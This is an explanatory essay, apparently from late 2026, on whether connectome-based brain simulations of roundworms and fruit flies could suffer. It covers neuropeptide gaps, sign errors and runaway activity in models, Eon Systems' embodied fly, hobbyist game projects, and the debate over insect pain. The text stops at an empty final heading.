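Worms keep responding to a tap after they finish reversing. Chew, Tanizawa and colleagues (2018), in *An Afferent Neuropeptide System Transmits Mechanosensory Signals Triggering Sensitization and Arousal*, found that worms crawl faster for up to two minutes after a tap and react more strongly to other threats during this time. The team engineered worms whose ASH neurons respond to light, and a flash made these worms back up further if they had recently been tapped. Five taps prolonged the effect.

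To test whether ASH itself had changed, the researchers measured its calcium activity while exposing worms to glycerol. ASH responded more strongly if something had just pressed on the worm's body, so the nociceptor had become more sensitive, as skin does around a burn.

Chew and colleagues then looked for mutants that lacked the lasting response, and found it much reduced in worms without a gene called *flp-20*. These worms feel touch and reverse from it normally, but they speed up less afterwards, and their ASH neurons don't become more sensitive. When the team restored the gene in the touch neurons alone, both the speeding up and the increased sensitivity came back.

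The gene *flp-20* encodes neuropeptides, called FLP-20, that the touch neurons release after a tap. FLP-20 activates a single neuron called RID, which responded to about 79% of touches in normal worms and 11% in worms without the gene. RID then releases other neuropeptides, which appear to sensitise ASH. Switching RID on with light was enough to strengthen the escape response. No synapse or gap junction joins RID to ASH, so someone who traced only the wiring would have no reason to link them.

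The agitation is rather selective. A tap doesn't make the worm more sensitive to a second tap, and a repellent smell speeds the worm up without sensitising ASH. The touch neurons also release a little FLP-20 all the time, which dulls the worm's response to attractive smells. Leaving FLP-20 out of a model would therefore change more than the response to danger.

### How far the signals depart from the wiring

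In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how much the wiring misses across the whole head. They used worms whose neurons respond to one colour of light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they aimed a brief pulse of light at one neuron and recorded how the others responded. In 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By their strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs (6%) had a working connection, direct or indirect.

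They compared the measurements with predictions from a connectome-based model that included every path through the wiring. Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to respond more. But across all pairs, R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was below zero, meaning the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair. When the team used a computer to find the best strength and sign for every wired connection, the fit improved but remained poor.

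Neuropeptides explain some of the gap. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in *unc-31* mutants, which can't properly release neuropeptides and some other chemicals. The mutants' signals fitted the wiring better than those of normal worms, though still badly. They also identified 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate entirely outside the wiring, and these signals travelled about as fast as the others. So neuropeptides can carry fast signals as well as slowly change the worm's overall state.

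RID was among the clearest examples. Stimulating it activated three types of sensory neuron that it has no direct connection to, and the response was weak or absent in the mutants. The three types detect high oxygen, repellent smells and irritating chemicals, all of which worms avoid. This fits with Chew and colleagues' finding that RID puts the worm on alert.

In another example, the temperature-sensing neuron AFD excites the neuron AIY, even though it releases glutamate onto AIY and AIY's receptors make glutamate inhibitory. A neuropeptide causes the excitation by outweighing the glutamate's effect. A careful modeller who knew only the wiring, the transmitter and the receptor would wrongly make this connection inhibitory.

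Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment or the model. The worms were immobilised, and the added genes had made the strain much less active than normal worms. The connectome-based model relied on timing assumptions that could be wrong. But these problems don't easily explain why so many neurons respond to RID in worms with a working *unc-31* gene and not in *unc-31* mutants, since both had the same added genes.

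*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps neuropeptide signals, which the wiring diagram leaves out. The map connects two neurons if one makes a neuropeptide, the other has a receptor for it, and both extend into the same part of the body. Even under cautious assumptions about how far neuropeptides travel, it contains about a third of all possible connections, compared with 2.5% for the synaptic map. Only about 5% of the neuropeptide connections are between neurons that also share a synapse.

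The command neurons AVA, AVD and AVE are among the 25 neurons with the most neuropeptide connections, so the cells that make the worm retreat are unusually open to chemical influence. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues inferred these connections from gene activity and from laboratory tests of which neuropeptides bind to which receptors, so their map shows only which neurons could signal to each other. A modeller who knows that a neuropeptide reaches AVA still doesn't know whether it prolongs a retreat or cuts it short.

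### Too calm, or unable to calm down

Researchers can use mutant worms to find out whether a model without neuropeptides would lack the lasting agitation or lack the means of ending it, because a worm that can't make a neuropeptide is missing the same signal as a model that leaves it out.

The evidence on the circuit that runs from the touch neurons through RID to ASH suggests that a model without neuropeptides would be too calm. Worms without *flp-20* retreat from a touch normally and then show little of the usual agitation. Even with perfect wiring, a model without neuropeptides would probably do the same. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models the neurons for forward and backward crawling, and its network settles into a steady state that favours forward crawling when nothing stimulates it. If that circuit is representative, a virtual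 worm would back up when its dish was tapped and then crawl on without the usual agitation.

Experiments with electric shocks suggest the opposite. *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response* (Tee, Young et al., 2023) found that a shock makes worms crawl two to three times as fast and leave their food. A five-second shock kept them fleeing for about a minute and a half. Mutants that can't make dopamine or serotonin behaved more or less normally, but mutants with a faulty *egl-3* gene, which is normally needed to process many neuropeptides, kept fleeing for much longer after the shock ended.

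So some neuropeptide normally helps the worm stop fleeing. Tee and colleagues didn't identify it or the neurons it acts on. FLP-20 belongs to a family of neuropeptides that *egl-3* helps make, so these worms probably had little of it, yet they still fled. Something else must start the fleeing and keep it going. If it's a loop of neurons that excite one another through synapses, a model with accurate wiring would include the loop but not the neuropeptide signal that helps stop the fleeing.

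The *egl-3* mutants also sped up less than normal worms during the milder shock. If fleeing feels bad, and faster fleeing feels worse, then losing the neuropeptides made the experience less intense but longer. It's hard to say whether that is better or worse for the worm.

No one can yet predict which outcome a particular model would produce after a shock. The worm needs certain calcium channels to respond to electricity, but researchers don't know which neurons sense it, so a modeller wouldn't know where to apply the virtual shock. Mutants are also an imperfect guide to models, because they grow up without the neuropeptide and may have adapted to its absence.

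A model could also go wrong in a way that no mutant does, because modellers who adjust synapses to match recordings from normal worms may unknowingly build the effects of neuropeptides into the wiring. Worms held still under a microscope, for example, may well be agitated, and synapses fitted to recordings from them might reproduce the agitation. Because synapses in these models generally don't change, the agitation would never wear off, whereas a real worm's fades in a minute or two.

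In *DD006*, a design document from February 2026, OpenWorm proposes adding the missing signals by modeling 31,479 neuropeptide interactions from Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues' map as a slow layer on top of the synapses. The main test is whether the layer reproduces the difference Randi and colleagues found between normal and *unc-31* worms, with a correlation above 0.3.

A correlation of 0.3 is a reasonable first target for such a noisy system, but it accounts for only about 9% of the variation, so the model could pass with many of its neuropeptides acting in the wrong direction. It could also gain the signals that start a state of alarm before the ones that stop it. In this respect, a half-finished neuropeptide layer might be worse than none. OpenWorm could reduce the risk by checking early that the virtual worm calms down after a disturbance, and does so more slowly without the neuropeptides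 that *egl-3* helps to make.

### Whether a worm can feel anything

This matters morally only if worms can feel. Tee and colleagues suggest that the response to shock may reflect a form of emotion, perhaps similar to fear. They rely on four features of emotion that the neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed for comparing species: an emotion outlasts its cause, grows with the strength of the cause, is good or bad for the animal, and affects responses to other things. The fleeing outlasts the shock, and a stronger shock makes it last longer. The worms also ignore food while they flee, though food normally has a strong effect on their behavior. Tee and colleagues take this as evidence that the state is bad for the worms and, more tentatively, that it affects other responses.

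The main objection is that all four features describe what a state does, and a state can do these things without feeling like anything. After an injury, a spinal cord cut off from the brain can respond to later stimuli with stronger reflexes for some time, and hardly anyone thinks the cord is in pain. A burglar alarm could be made to ring for longer after a harder knock. The worm also has very few neurons for combining information about its body, its surroundings and its needs, and such integration is important in many theories of consciousness.

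Evidence that a threat changes the worm's behaviour as a whole would count for more than persistence alone, but the findings are mixed. Abandoning food is a fairly broad change. But the agitation after a tap makes the worm more sensitive to only some threats, which looks less like fear than like a few separate adjustments to its senses. It seems reasonable to think that worms are less likely than flies or fish to have feelings, but not to rule it out.

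The existing models are less likely to feel than real worms are. The best evidence for feeling in a worm comes from states that outlast their cause, and the models omit some of the signals that produce and regulate those states. Even someone who finds Tee and colleagues persuasive has little reason to worry about a simulated worm that can crawl for 15 milliseconds. The possibility of feeling would be harder to dismiss in a model that had senses and neuropeptides and ran for several minutes.

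## The fruit fly model given a virtual body in March 2026

On 8 March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's video shows a virtual fly walking across sand, stopping to clean its antennae and eating slices of banana. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the fly "a real uploaded animal".

The brain in the video is a model that neuroscientists published in 2024, and separate software moves the legs. A fly built this way can walk normally while its brain model is in a very abnormal state, so its behaviour is weak evidence of whether anything has gone wrong in the brain model.

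### How the brain model works

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 127,400 neurons in an adult fly's brain. The model's wiring comes from FlyWire, the connectome presented in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*.

The model also has to specify whether each synapse excites or inhibits. A program guesses the transmitter at each synapse from its appearance in the images. Shiu and colleagues treated GABA and glutamate as inhibitory and the other transmitters as excitatory. They gave each neuron a single sign for all its outputs, by majority vote, so a wrong sign reverses the neuron's effect on every cell it connects to. About 55% of the neurons in FlyWire seem to release acetylcholine, which excites, while 24% release glutamate and 14% GABA. The other 7% release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine,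 which are neuromodulators, but the model treats them as ordinary excitatory transmitters.

Every neuron is an identical leaky integrate-and-fire unit that rests at −52 millivolts (mV) and spikes at −45 mV. A spike pushes the voltage of each connected neuron up or down after 1.8 milliseconds, and the push then fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The size of the push is the number of synapses between the two neurons times 0.275 mV, a constant used for the whole brain.

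That constant is the only number the team adjusted. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

### How well the model predicts a real fly

To test the model, Shiu and colleagues stimulated chosen neurons in software and compared the response with that of live flies, often by switching the same neurons on or off with light. Stimulating the sugar neurons in the model made MN9 fire in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 versions.

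Their largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region. The model predicted that 11 types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would do nothing, 4 produced some extension. The model also predicted that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, and tests in live flies confirmed this. Researchers had previously thought these neurons made food more attractive. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a companion study used the model to find circuits that make a walking fly stop.

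Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with the experiments. The figure falls to 84% without the screen of 106 neuron types, whose results were fairly easy to predict because most types of neuron don't move the proboscis.

Press reports give other figures or interpret these differently. Andregg credits the uploaded fly with "91% behavior accuracy", but the 91% in the paper is for the brain model without a body. A newsletter excerpt in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* says that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That number may come from the screen, where the model was right about 101 of the 106 types. Wright's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* says that the virtual neurons match the firing of real ones with 95% accuracy. Shiu and colleagues did not measure this, and they warn that the model's absolute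 firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

The team also deliberately halved the strength of inhibition throughout the model's brain, and accuracy fell only from 91% to 88%. A model that accidentally had far too little inhibition could therefore pass nearly all of their tests. Accuracy probably fell so little because the tests start from a silent brain, which has little activity to restrain.

Reversing the sign of glutamate, which affects about a quarter of the neurons, was easier to detect. The screen's false positive rate rose from 1% to 16%, and bitter taste stopped suppressing feeding, so this fault weakened an aversive signal instead of strengthening it.

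### When a neuron loses its inhibition

A single neuron shows how a missing connection can produce constant activity. Let v be the neuron's voltage above its resting level and I its total input, both in millivolts. In Shiu and colleagues' model the voltage then follows

τ · dv/dt = I − v

where τ, the time constant, is 20 milliseconds. The voltage moves towards I, quickly at first and then more slowly. If it reaches the threshold, 7 mV above rest, the neuron spikes, returns to rest and cannot respond for the next 2.2 milliseconds (the refractory period).

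Suppose this neuron relays signals from nociceptors into the brain and receives a steady 12 mV of excitation and 8 mV of inhibition. The net input is 4 mV, so the voltage levels off at 4 mV and the neuron stays silent. It will start to fire if an injury adds more than 3 mV.

If the modeller leaves out the inhibitory neuron, the voltage climbs towards 12 mV instead. The time it takes to reach the threshold is

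t = τ · ln(I / (I − 7)) = 20 × ln(12 / 5) ≈ 17.5 milliseconds.

Including the refractory period, the neuron spikes every 19.7 milliseconds, or about 51 times a second, although nothing has injured the virtual fly. A sign error can have a larger effect than an omission, because the 8 mV then adds to the excitation.

| Condition | Net input | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct wiring | 12 − 8 = 4 mV | silent |
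| Inhibition left out | 12 mV | about 51 a second |
| Inhibition given the wrong sign | 12 + 8 = 20 mV | about 92 a second |
| Excitation given the wrong sign | −12 − 8 = −20 mV | silent |

In the last case the relay is very hard to activate even when something does injure the fly.

The steady input is a simplification. In the model itself, input comes in pulses and starts again from zero after each spike, so the rates would be somewhat lower. The amounts of input are still plausible. With the model's constants, about 870 synapses, each active ten times a second, would supply 12 mV.

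Nothing in Shiu and colleagues' model fires until someone stimulates it, so at rest there is no excitation for missing inhibition to release. This partly protects the model against missing inhibition, but it's also a known inaccuracy. For example, stimulating a type of neuron called Phantom makes a live fly extend its proboscis, which the model fails to predict. The team suspects that Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which normally inhibits a third that drives the proboscis. In the model the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it does nothing. Adding resting activity to fix such errors will also make the model more vulnerable to missing inhibition.

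A simulated neuron's firing does not by itself show that the model feels anything, because the equation describes a voltage and would describe a leaky capacitor in a radio equally well. A relay stuck at 51 spikes a second could matter morally only if the model can feel at all and those spikes affect the rest of the network as spikes from a real injury would. Even the sentience of living insects is uncertain. The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Wright that it is "a category error" to infer experience from the simulation of a conscious system, a much stronger claim that functionalists would reject.

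### A real sign error, and activity that would not stop

Modellers have already made a sign error of this kind. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) applied Shiu and colleagues' parameters to a newer connectome with 172,433 neurons, which includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

In a living fly, a pair of neurons known as APL inhibits the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about smells. Partly because of this, only 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells respond to any one odour. APL releases GABA, which the connectome's annotations list as its verified transmitter. But the model uses a program's prediction that APL releases acetylcholine, so its two APL neurons excite the Kenyon cells through 22,926 synapses.

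With the published parameters, an odour made 68% of the Kenyon cells fire. The network stayed quiet if it started quiet, but a weak input from the smell receptors activated it, and 67% of the Kenyon cells were still firing after the input ended.

The sign error was a minor cause of the excess activity. When Minnick and colleagues silenced one of the two APL cells, the share of active Kenyon cells fell only to 61%. Most of the excess came from a loop earlier in the smell pathway, in which relay neurons excite local neurons that excite them back. After the team cut the output of these local neurons to 15% of its original strength, a typical odour activated about 7% of the Kenyon cells. About 4% fired with no input, and activity returned to that level once an input ended.

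Kenyon cells are not pain neurons, and there's no particular reason to think this state would be unpleasant. But in a circuit that signals harm, the same kind of loop could keep the signal going after one brief stimulus until someone stops the program. Minnick and colleagues could recognise the state as abnormal because other researchers had measured how many Kenyon cells respond in living flies. A modeller would have no such figure for a circuit that nobody has recorded.

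### How Eon gave the model a body

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company connected Shiu and colleagues' model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a fly. The program repeats four steps.

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust settling on the antennae, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
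2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into commands such as walking forward, turning or grooming.
4. Separate controllers carry out the commands for 15 milliseconds, and the movement changes what the fly senses.

Most of the output neurons in the third step are descending neurons. A living fly has more than 1,000 of these, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. In the virtual fly, two types, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, oDN1 sets forward speed, and antennal descending neurons start grooming. MN9 starts feeding. The company compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which someone can use to predict much of where the car will go without modeling the engine.

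Eon Systems used walking controllers that had already learned to imitate real flies. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the demonstration includes none of the about 15,000 nerve cord neurons that turn the brain's commands into leg movements in a living fly. The team set by hand how strongly a stimulus activates the sensory neurons and how strongly the descending neurons affect the body. They also fed in activity from a separate model of the fly's visual system, but called it somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does.

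The company acknowledges that the model has no plasticity, so it can't learn, and that it largely lacks hormones and internal states such as hunger and arousal. It also leaves out the shapes of neurons and the variety of their ion channels. The program uses only a small subset of the fly's senses and produces only a handful of its behaviours. The company adds that a 15-millisecond step may be too long for some of these behaviours.

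Some of these gaps make suffering less likely. CyberChild had only about a thousand switches, but it had a blood sugar level and could run out of milk. Eon's fly has over a hundred times as many units. It eats when it touches sugar, but the sugar doesn't satisfy any need, so the fly can't starve or get stuck in a state of hunger.

### The upload claim and its critics

Andregg's announcement also mentions the fly's welfare. He wrote that nobody knows what its experience is, that the company takes the possibility of experience seriously, and that it is working on a rich environment for the fly. He went further in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), saying that he and his colleagues think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense". If he is right, the rich environment is well meant but would not help much against a software fault, because a circuit stuck in alarm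 would stay stuck whatever the fly's surroundings.

Few outside experts accepted the word "upload". The fly researcher Alexander Bates told The Verge that Eon still hadn't explained the 91% figure, and that "the fly does not fly". Birch objected to calling anything an uploaded animal, because even a perfect brain emulation would leave out the rest of the animal. Shiu, who now works at Eon, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the system is not a full copy of a fly, and said he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

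Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes the most detailed criticism of the method. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues that a body that can already balance, walk and groom does much of what the brain would otherwise do. The body's controllers turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a tidy step, so even a random generator could appear to behave like a fly. The foundation wants modellers to compare activity inside the emulation with activity in living flies, both when the fly is doing something and when it isn't. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced with three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

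Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested this worry in *The digital sphinx*. They attached a model of the roundworm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body, and connected the body's 148 position sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random. Then they trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints, rewarding it for imitating the movements of real flies. The virtual fly walks very realistically, even though the modelled neurons are those of an animal without legs. They conclude that a model can reproduce an animal's behaviour without reproducing its biology.

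They posted the work about two weeks after Eon's announcement, and the journal eLife published it with reviews in August 2026. The reviewers found the basic point solid but wanted more tests, such as replacing the worm's wiring with random connections. One suggested that the worm's nervous system might be supplying a useful rhythm, since both crawling and walking are rhythmic. The same reviewer asked whether anyone could have told from the results alone that the model was meaningless, if the team had not known it from the start. A modeller whose brain model has an unsuspected fault faces much the same problem, with only the results to reveal it.

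Brunton and colleagues made the sphinx differently from Eon's fly. They trained their network on the worm's activity, while Eon chose the connections by hand and used existing controllers. An exact comparison would need Eon's code, but the company had published only the brain model, not the part that connects it to the body, when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared. Srinivas Turaga, who studies fly connectomes, told The Transmitter that any random network connected in this way might produce a walking fly.

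Minnick and colleagues later ran a similar test with their own model in the same virtual body. With the real wiring, their flies reached 95% of 32 odour sources hidden behind obstacles. When they shuffled the wiring but kept the number and sign of each neuron's connections, the flies reached 18%. So the wiring can matter a great deal when the body depends on it to navigate. It is unclear how much the wiring mattered in Eon's video, where the fly had simpler tasks.

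### How a normal walk can hide an abnormal brain

There is little reason to think the fly in Eon's video was in distress. But distress would be hard to notice in a better model built the same way, because the program reads only a few of the brain's neurons. If the relay neuron in the worked example fired 51 times a second and none of that activity reached the steering or grooming neurons, the fly would walk to the banana as usual.

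In the brain model, neurons that detect an approaching object activate the neurons that make a fly flee. Eon has not yet connected these escape neurons to the virtual body, so a growing shadow could activate them while the virtual fly kept eating.

Minnick and colleagues' fly has a similar gap, even though it includes the nerve cord. In the model, the neurons that make a living fly walk backwards activate some leg motor neurons, but a fixed rule converts that activity into forward steps. The virtual fly would therefore step forward when its retreat circuit was active. Steering is also partly reversed. Stronger activity on one side, like that produced by the neuron DNa02, turns the virtual body away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. The virtual flies still reached nearly every odour source.

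If the neurons that start grooming fired constantly, the fly would keep cleaning its antennae, and someone would investigate. With a hand-built connection between brain and body, the quickest fix might be to raise the level of activity at which grooming starts. The fly would then look normal, but the neurons would still be firing constantly. Training the connection could hide the fault without anyone deciding to. Brunton and colleagues' network learned to produce a fly's walk from a worm's nervous system, and a similar network could presumably learn to produce one from a fly brain stuck in a state of alarm.

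Strange behaviour can also mislead, by suggesting suffering where there may be none. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a hobbyist's attempt to rebuild part of Eon's demonstration on a laptop and make the fly groom. Its front legs flailed so wildly that a reader compared it to break-dancing. The hobbyist suspected the code that calculated the positions of the legs, though an observer might have taken the flailing for agony.

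## Fruit fly brain models in video games, September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Google Research and HHMI Janelia, an American research institute, announced a map of the whole brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Within days, hobbyists turned the map into running models and connected them to Doom, Minecraft and Super Mario 64. In the Doom project, damage to the player stimulates two cells of a type that can make a living fly learn to avoid things.

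These models are probably too crude to feel anything, but anyone with a computer can use them to activate simulated versions of cells that signal danger or injury. Researchers only partly understand what those cells do in a fly.

### How the map reached the games

The new map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). According to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), the data had been online since June, but the project became widely known only when *Cell* published the finished paper in September. HHMI Janelia distributes the data under a licence that allows almost any use with credit to the source.

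The map supplies the wiring and predicted neurotransmitters, but developers have to decide how the neurons behave, what the senses receive, which neurons work the game's controls and whether anything can learn. Several developers used the same integrate-and-fire neurons, taken from Shiu and colleagues' model.

*The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes a Minecraft add-on that stores its brain model's wiring in a file of only about 23 megabytes. Its developer dropped every connection with fewer than five synaptic contacts, which left 6.3 million connections. Another hobbyist's model, built from the same map, has 25.6 million. The dropped connections are individually weak, but together they could provide much of a neuron's inhibition.

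By late September there were hundreds of these projects. One fly traded Bitcoin and another practised parallel parking.

### The Doom project

The software engineer Alex Wormuth announced the Doom project on 6 September. Each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and the program turns the resulting activity into moves. In a post quoted by Gizmodo (2026), Wormuth explained that the program also sends a training signal to a pair of PPL101 dopamine cells whenever the player takes damage. He wanted to find out whether the fly would learn to survive. TechSpot (2026) reported that he had published the code and a live page showing the training, but said it was unclear whether the model could learn the game.

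One obstacle is that the model barely responds to visual input. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist's account of connecting the same map to a webcam and a small walking machine, explains why. In a living fly, the cells in the first layers of the visual system signal with smoothly changing voltages instead of spikes. When a modeller replaces them with spiking neurons, the signal gets through the first relay after the eye and then fades. The neurons that should carry the picture to the central brain fired 0.9 times a second whatever the camera was pointing at. The Doom project feeds a constant current into that first relay to help the signal get through, but according to its notes, the neurons it reads still stayed silent when the fly was shown the game.

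The Doom fly receives its punishment without seeing the monster that caused it, so even a perfect learner could not connect the two. If the model could feel the stimulus, its situation would resemble that of an animal given shocks it could neither predict nor prevent.

### What PPL101 cells do in a living fly

PPL101 is a type of neuron in PPL1, a cluster of about a dozen dopamine neurons on each side of the brain. These neurons release dopamine in the mushroom body, the region where Kenyon cells represent smells and flies store memories of them.

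In the standard experiment on fly memory, a fly gets electric shocks while it smells an odour, and it avoids that odour afterwards. Adamo explains in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?* (2019) that the shock activates dopamine neurons, and that the fly would learn nothing from the shock without their input to the mushroom body. Claridge-Chang and colleagues showed in *Writing Memories with Light-Addressable Reinforcement Circuitry* (2009) that activating dopamine neurons is enough to make the fly learn. They engineered flies so that a flash of light would activate chosen dopamine neurons, and used the flash in place of the shock. The flies then avoided the odour, although nothing had hurt them while they smelled it. The team traced the effect to the PPL1 cluster of dopamine neurons.

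Later work showed that when dopamine arrives while a particular set of Kenyon cells is active, it weakens those cells' connections to neurons that encourage the fly to approach. The next time the fly meets that smell, those neurons receive a weaker signal, and the fly is more likely to turn away.

None of this requires the dopamine signal to feel bad. A chess program can lower its estimate of a move that lost it a game, and nobody thinks this hurts the program. In the fly, dopamine weakens connections in one small part of the mushroom body, and it could do so whether or not the rest of the brain registers anything. Adamo describes an even simpler case, in which a cockroach's leg connected to a detached cluster of about 1,000 neurons shows a change resembling learned helplessness, the state in which animals that could not escape earlier shocks are slow to learn to avoid later ones. She writes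 that either a leg with 1,000 neurons can be depressed or this kind of learning doesn't need a psychological experience.

The experiments don't show that the signal is unfelt, either. If a shock hurts a fly, the pain could arise before the signal reaches the dopamine neurons, in which case stimulating them directly with a flash of light would bypass it. The pain could also arise from the dopamine's later effects, and then the flash would hurt too. Krashes and colleagues reported in 2009 that dopamine neurons of this type keep well-fed flies from acting on their memories of food, so their activity doesn't simply signal punishment.

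Stimulating these dopamine neurons in a game may have yet another effect. In Shiu and colleagues' model, dopamine is excitatory and the connections never change. Unless the programmer adds a learning rule, a pulse to PPL101 only brings the cells that neuron connects to closer to firing for a few milliseconds.

*Fly Rig Anatomy* reports a fault in which almost any stimulus sets off a loop of about 410 cells in the smell pathway and mushroom body, which then fire 400 times a second and never stop. This is close to the model neurons' limit of about 455 spikes a second, set by a 2.2-millisecond pause after each spike. Unlike living neurons, they do not tire. In living flies, Kenyon cells also send signals back to the dopamine neurons, so in a model with this fault the PPL1 cells might keep firing long after the damage was over. A programmer could check this in a few minutes by plotting the PPL1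 cells' activity.

### The cells that detect a burn

For someone who wants to hurt a virtual fly, the sensory cells that detect injury (nociceptors) are a more obvious target than PPL1 neurons, which are further into the brain. Biologists had studied nociceptors in detail in larvae but identified them in adult flies only recently. In the doctoral dissertation *Beyond Reflex*, Jones (2025) still called the adult system "largely uncharted".

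In October 2025, Jones, Sustar and colleagues, in *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, reported a search for the missing cells. They engineered flies so that red light would activate one class of body-sensing neuron at a time, put them in a bowl 10 centimetres across and lit parts of the floor for 30 seconds. Most classes only made the flies pause or groom. One class, the multidendritic neurons of the abdomen, made them run and jump, then avoid the places that had been lit. The avoidance lasted at least 30 seconds after the light went off and grew stronger from one trial to the next. A fly has about 30 of these neurons, which branch over the surface of the abdomen.

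The team then found that a probe heated to 40°C activated the cells in all five flies tested, while one at room temperature did not. Stretching, squashing or puncturing the abdomen did not consistently activate them. This is odd, because the cells have active genes for channels that detect touch, and in larvae the same neurons respond to mechanical damage as well as heat. Jones suggests that the adult cells might need heat and pressure together before they respond to touch, but nobody has established that.

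Headless flies kicked and groomed their abdomens when the light came on but never ran, so running away depends on the brain. The wiring is consistent with this, since nearly half of the nociceptors' output synapses are onto neurons that carry signals from the nerve cord to the brain, compared with less than 30% for touch and posture neurons. Jones and colleagues activated three groups of these ascending neurons separately. All three made flies walk faster, one also made them jump, and only one produced lasting avoidance. The group that produced lasting avoidance connects to brain regions involved in learned avoidance, with pathways to dopamine neurons that help form aversive memories. A burn and Wormuth's stimulus may therefore act on some of the same circuits.

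These nociceptors mainly receive excitatory feedback, whereas many sensory neurons receive inhibition that weakens their signals. Jones and colleagues think this feedback could make the nociceptors more sensitive after an injury. In a model whose neurons never fatigue, it could also keep them firing.

The other detail is that a pair of climbing neurons releases both GABA and serotonin. Jones's own connectome-based model predicts that the nociceptive network becomes hyperexcitable without this pair. A model that includes the pair could have the same problem. Shiu and colleagues' method treats each neuron as either excitatory or inhibitory, so if the program that predicts transmitters labelled these two cells as serotonin neurons, they would excite the network in the model instead of calming it.

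FlyWire covers only the brain, so a model based on it has no abdominal nociceptors to stimulate. The male map also includes the nerve cord, where the fibres of these nociceptors end. A hobbyist could look up the roughly 30 cells and build a game in which players burn the fly by clicking on it. The on-screen fly's behaviour would depend on how the hobbyist had connected it to the model's outputs, so it might jump, or it might keep grooming while the model's nociceptors fired at full rate.

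### Whether it would hurt a real fly

Biologists disagree about whether burns hurt living flies. Gibbons and colleagues, in *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), reviewed the evidence against eight criteria and judged that adult flies met six, which they counted as strong evidence of pain. The criteria, as Jones summarises them, include dedicated nociceptors, neurons that integrate their signals, chemicals that modulate the response, flexible behaviour and memory of harm. Jones and colleagues argue that their results add to the evidence, since adult flies have nociceptors of their own and pathways from them to integrative parts of the brain, and show avoidance that outlasts the stimulus.

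Adamo thinks insect pain is unlikely. She argues that in people, injury signals first pass through a nociceptive network that can change behaviour without the person feeling anything, and pain comes a fraction of a second later, when a wider network combines those signals with emotion, memory and other information. Insects appear to have something like the first network but not the second. Their injury signals go separately to the mushroom bodies and to the central complex, a region important for navigation. These two regions aren't directly connected, and each has few output neurons.

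Some insect behaviour supports her view. Adult insects of several species walk on damaged limbs, and some keep eating while another animal eats them. Injured Mormon crickets will eat their own internal organs. She adds that even a modest experience of pain would require some neurons, and that it isn't clear what an insect would gain from it, since fairly simple circuits can produce adaptive behaviour without experience.

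The behavioural evidence is less decisive than it looks. An insect that ignores a wound may be suppressing the signal, as a soldier sometimes does in battle, and the ability to do so in some situations is part of the criteria. Adamo herself cites males of some species, which let the female eat them during mating, as an example of insects inhibiting their response to injury. A male that didn't would probably leave fewer offspring. Limping would also help an insect less than it helps a mammal, because an adult insect's leg doesn't heal the way a mammal's does.

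Her anatomical argument is stronger, but it rests partly on a lack of evidence as of 2019. She acknowledges that the mushroom bodies and the central complex both connect to a poorly understood region nearby, where their signals might meet. The new map lets researchers trace the connections through that region. Even if they find many, this would show only that the two regions can exchange information, not that the fly combines it into anything like pain.

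Both sides of the dispute give some reason to doubt that the game models feel pain. If Adamo is right, copying a fly's wiring copies a brain without the network that pain needs. If Gibbons and colleagues are right, much of their case depends on things that flies do and the models don't. A typical model has the nociceptors and the integrating neurons, at least nominally, but has no working neuromodulators and can't trade off avoiding a burn against getting food. Someone who is fairly confident that flies feel pain could consistently be much less confident that the Doom fly does.

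### What the demos leave out

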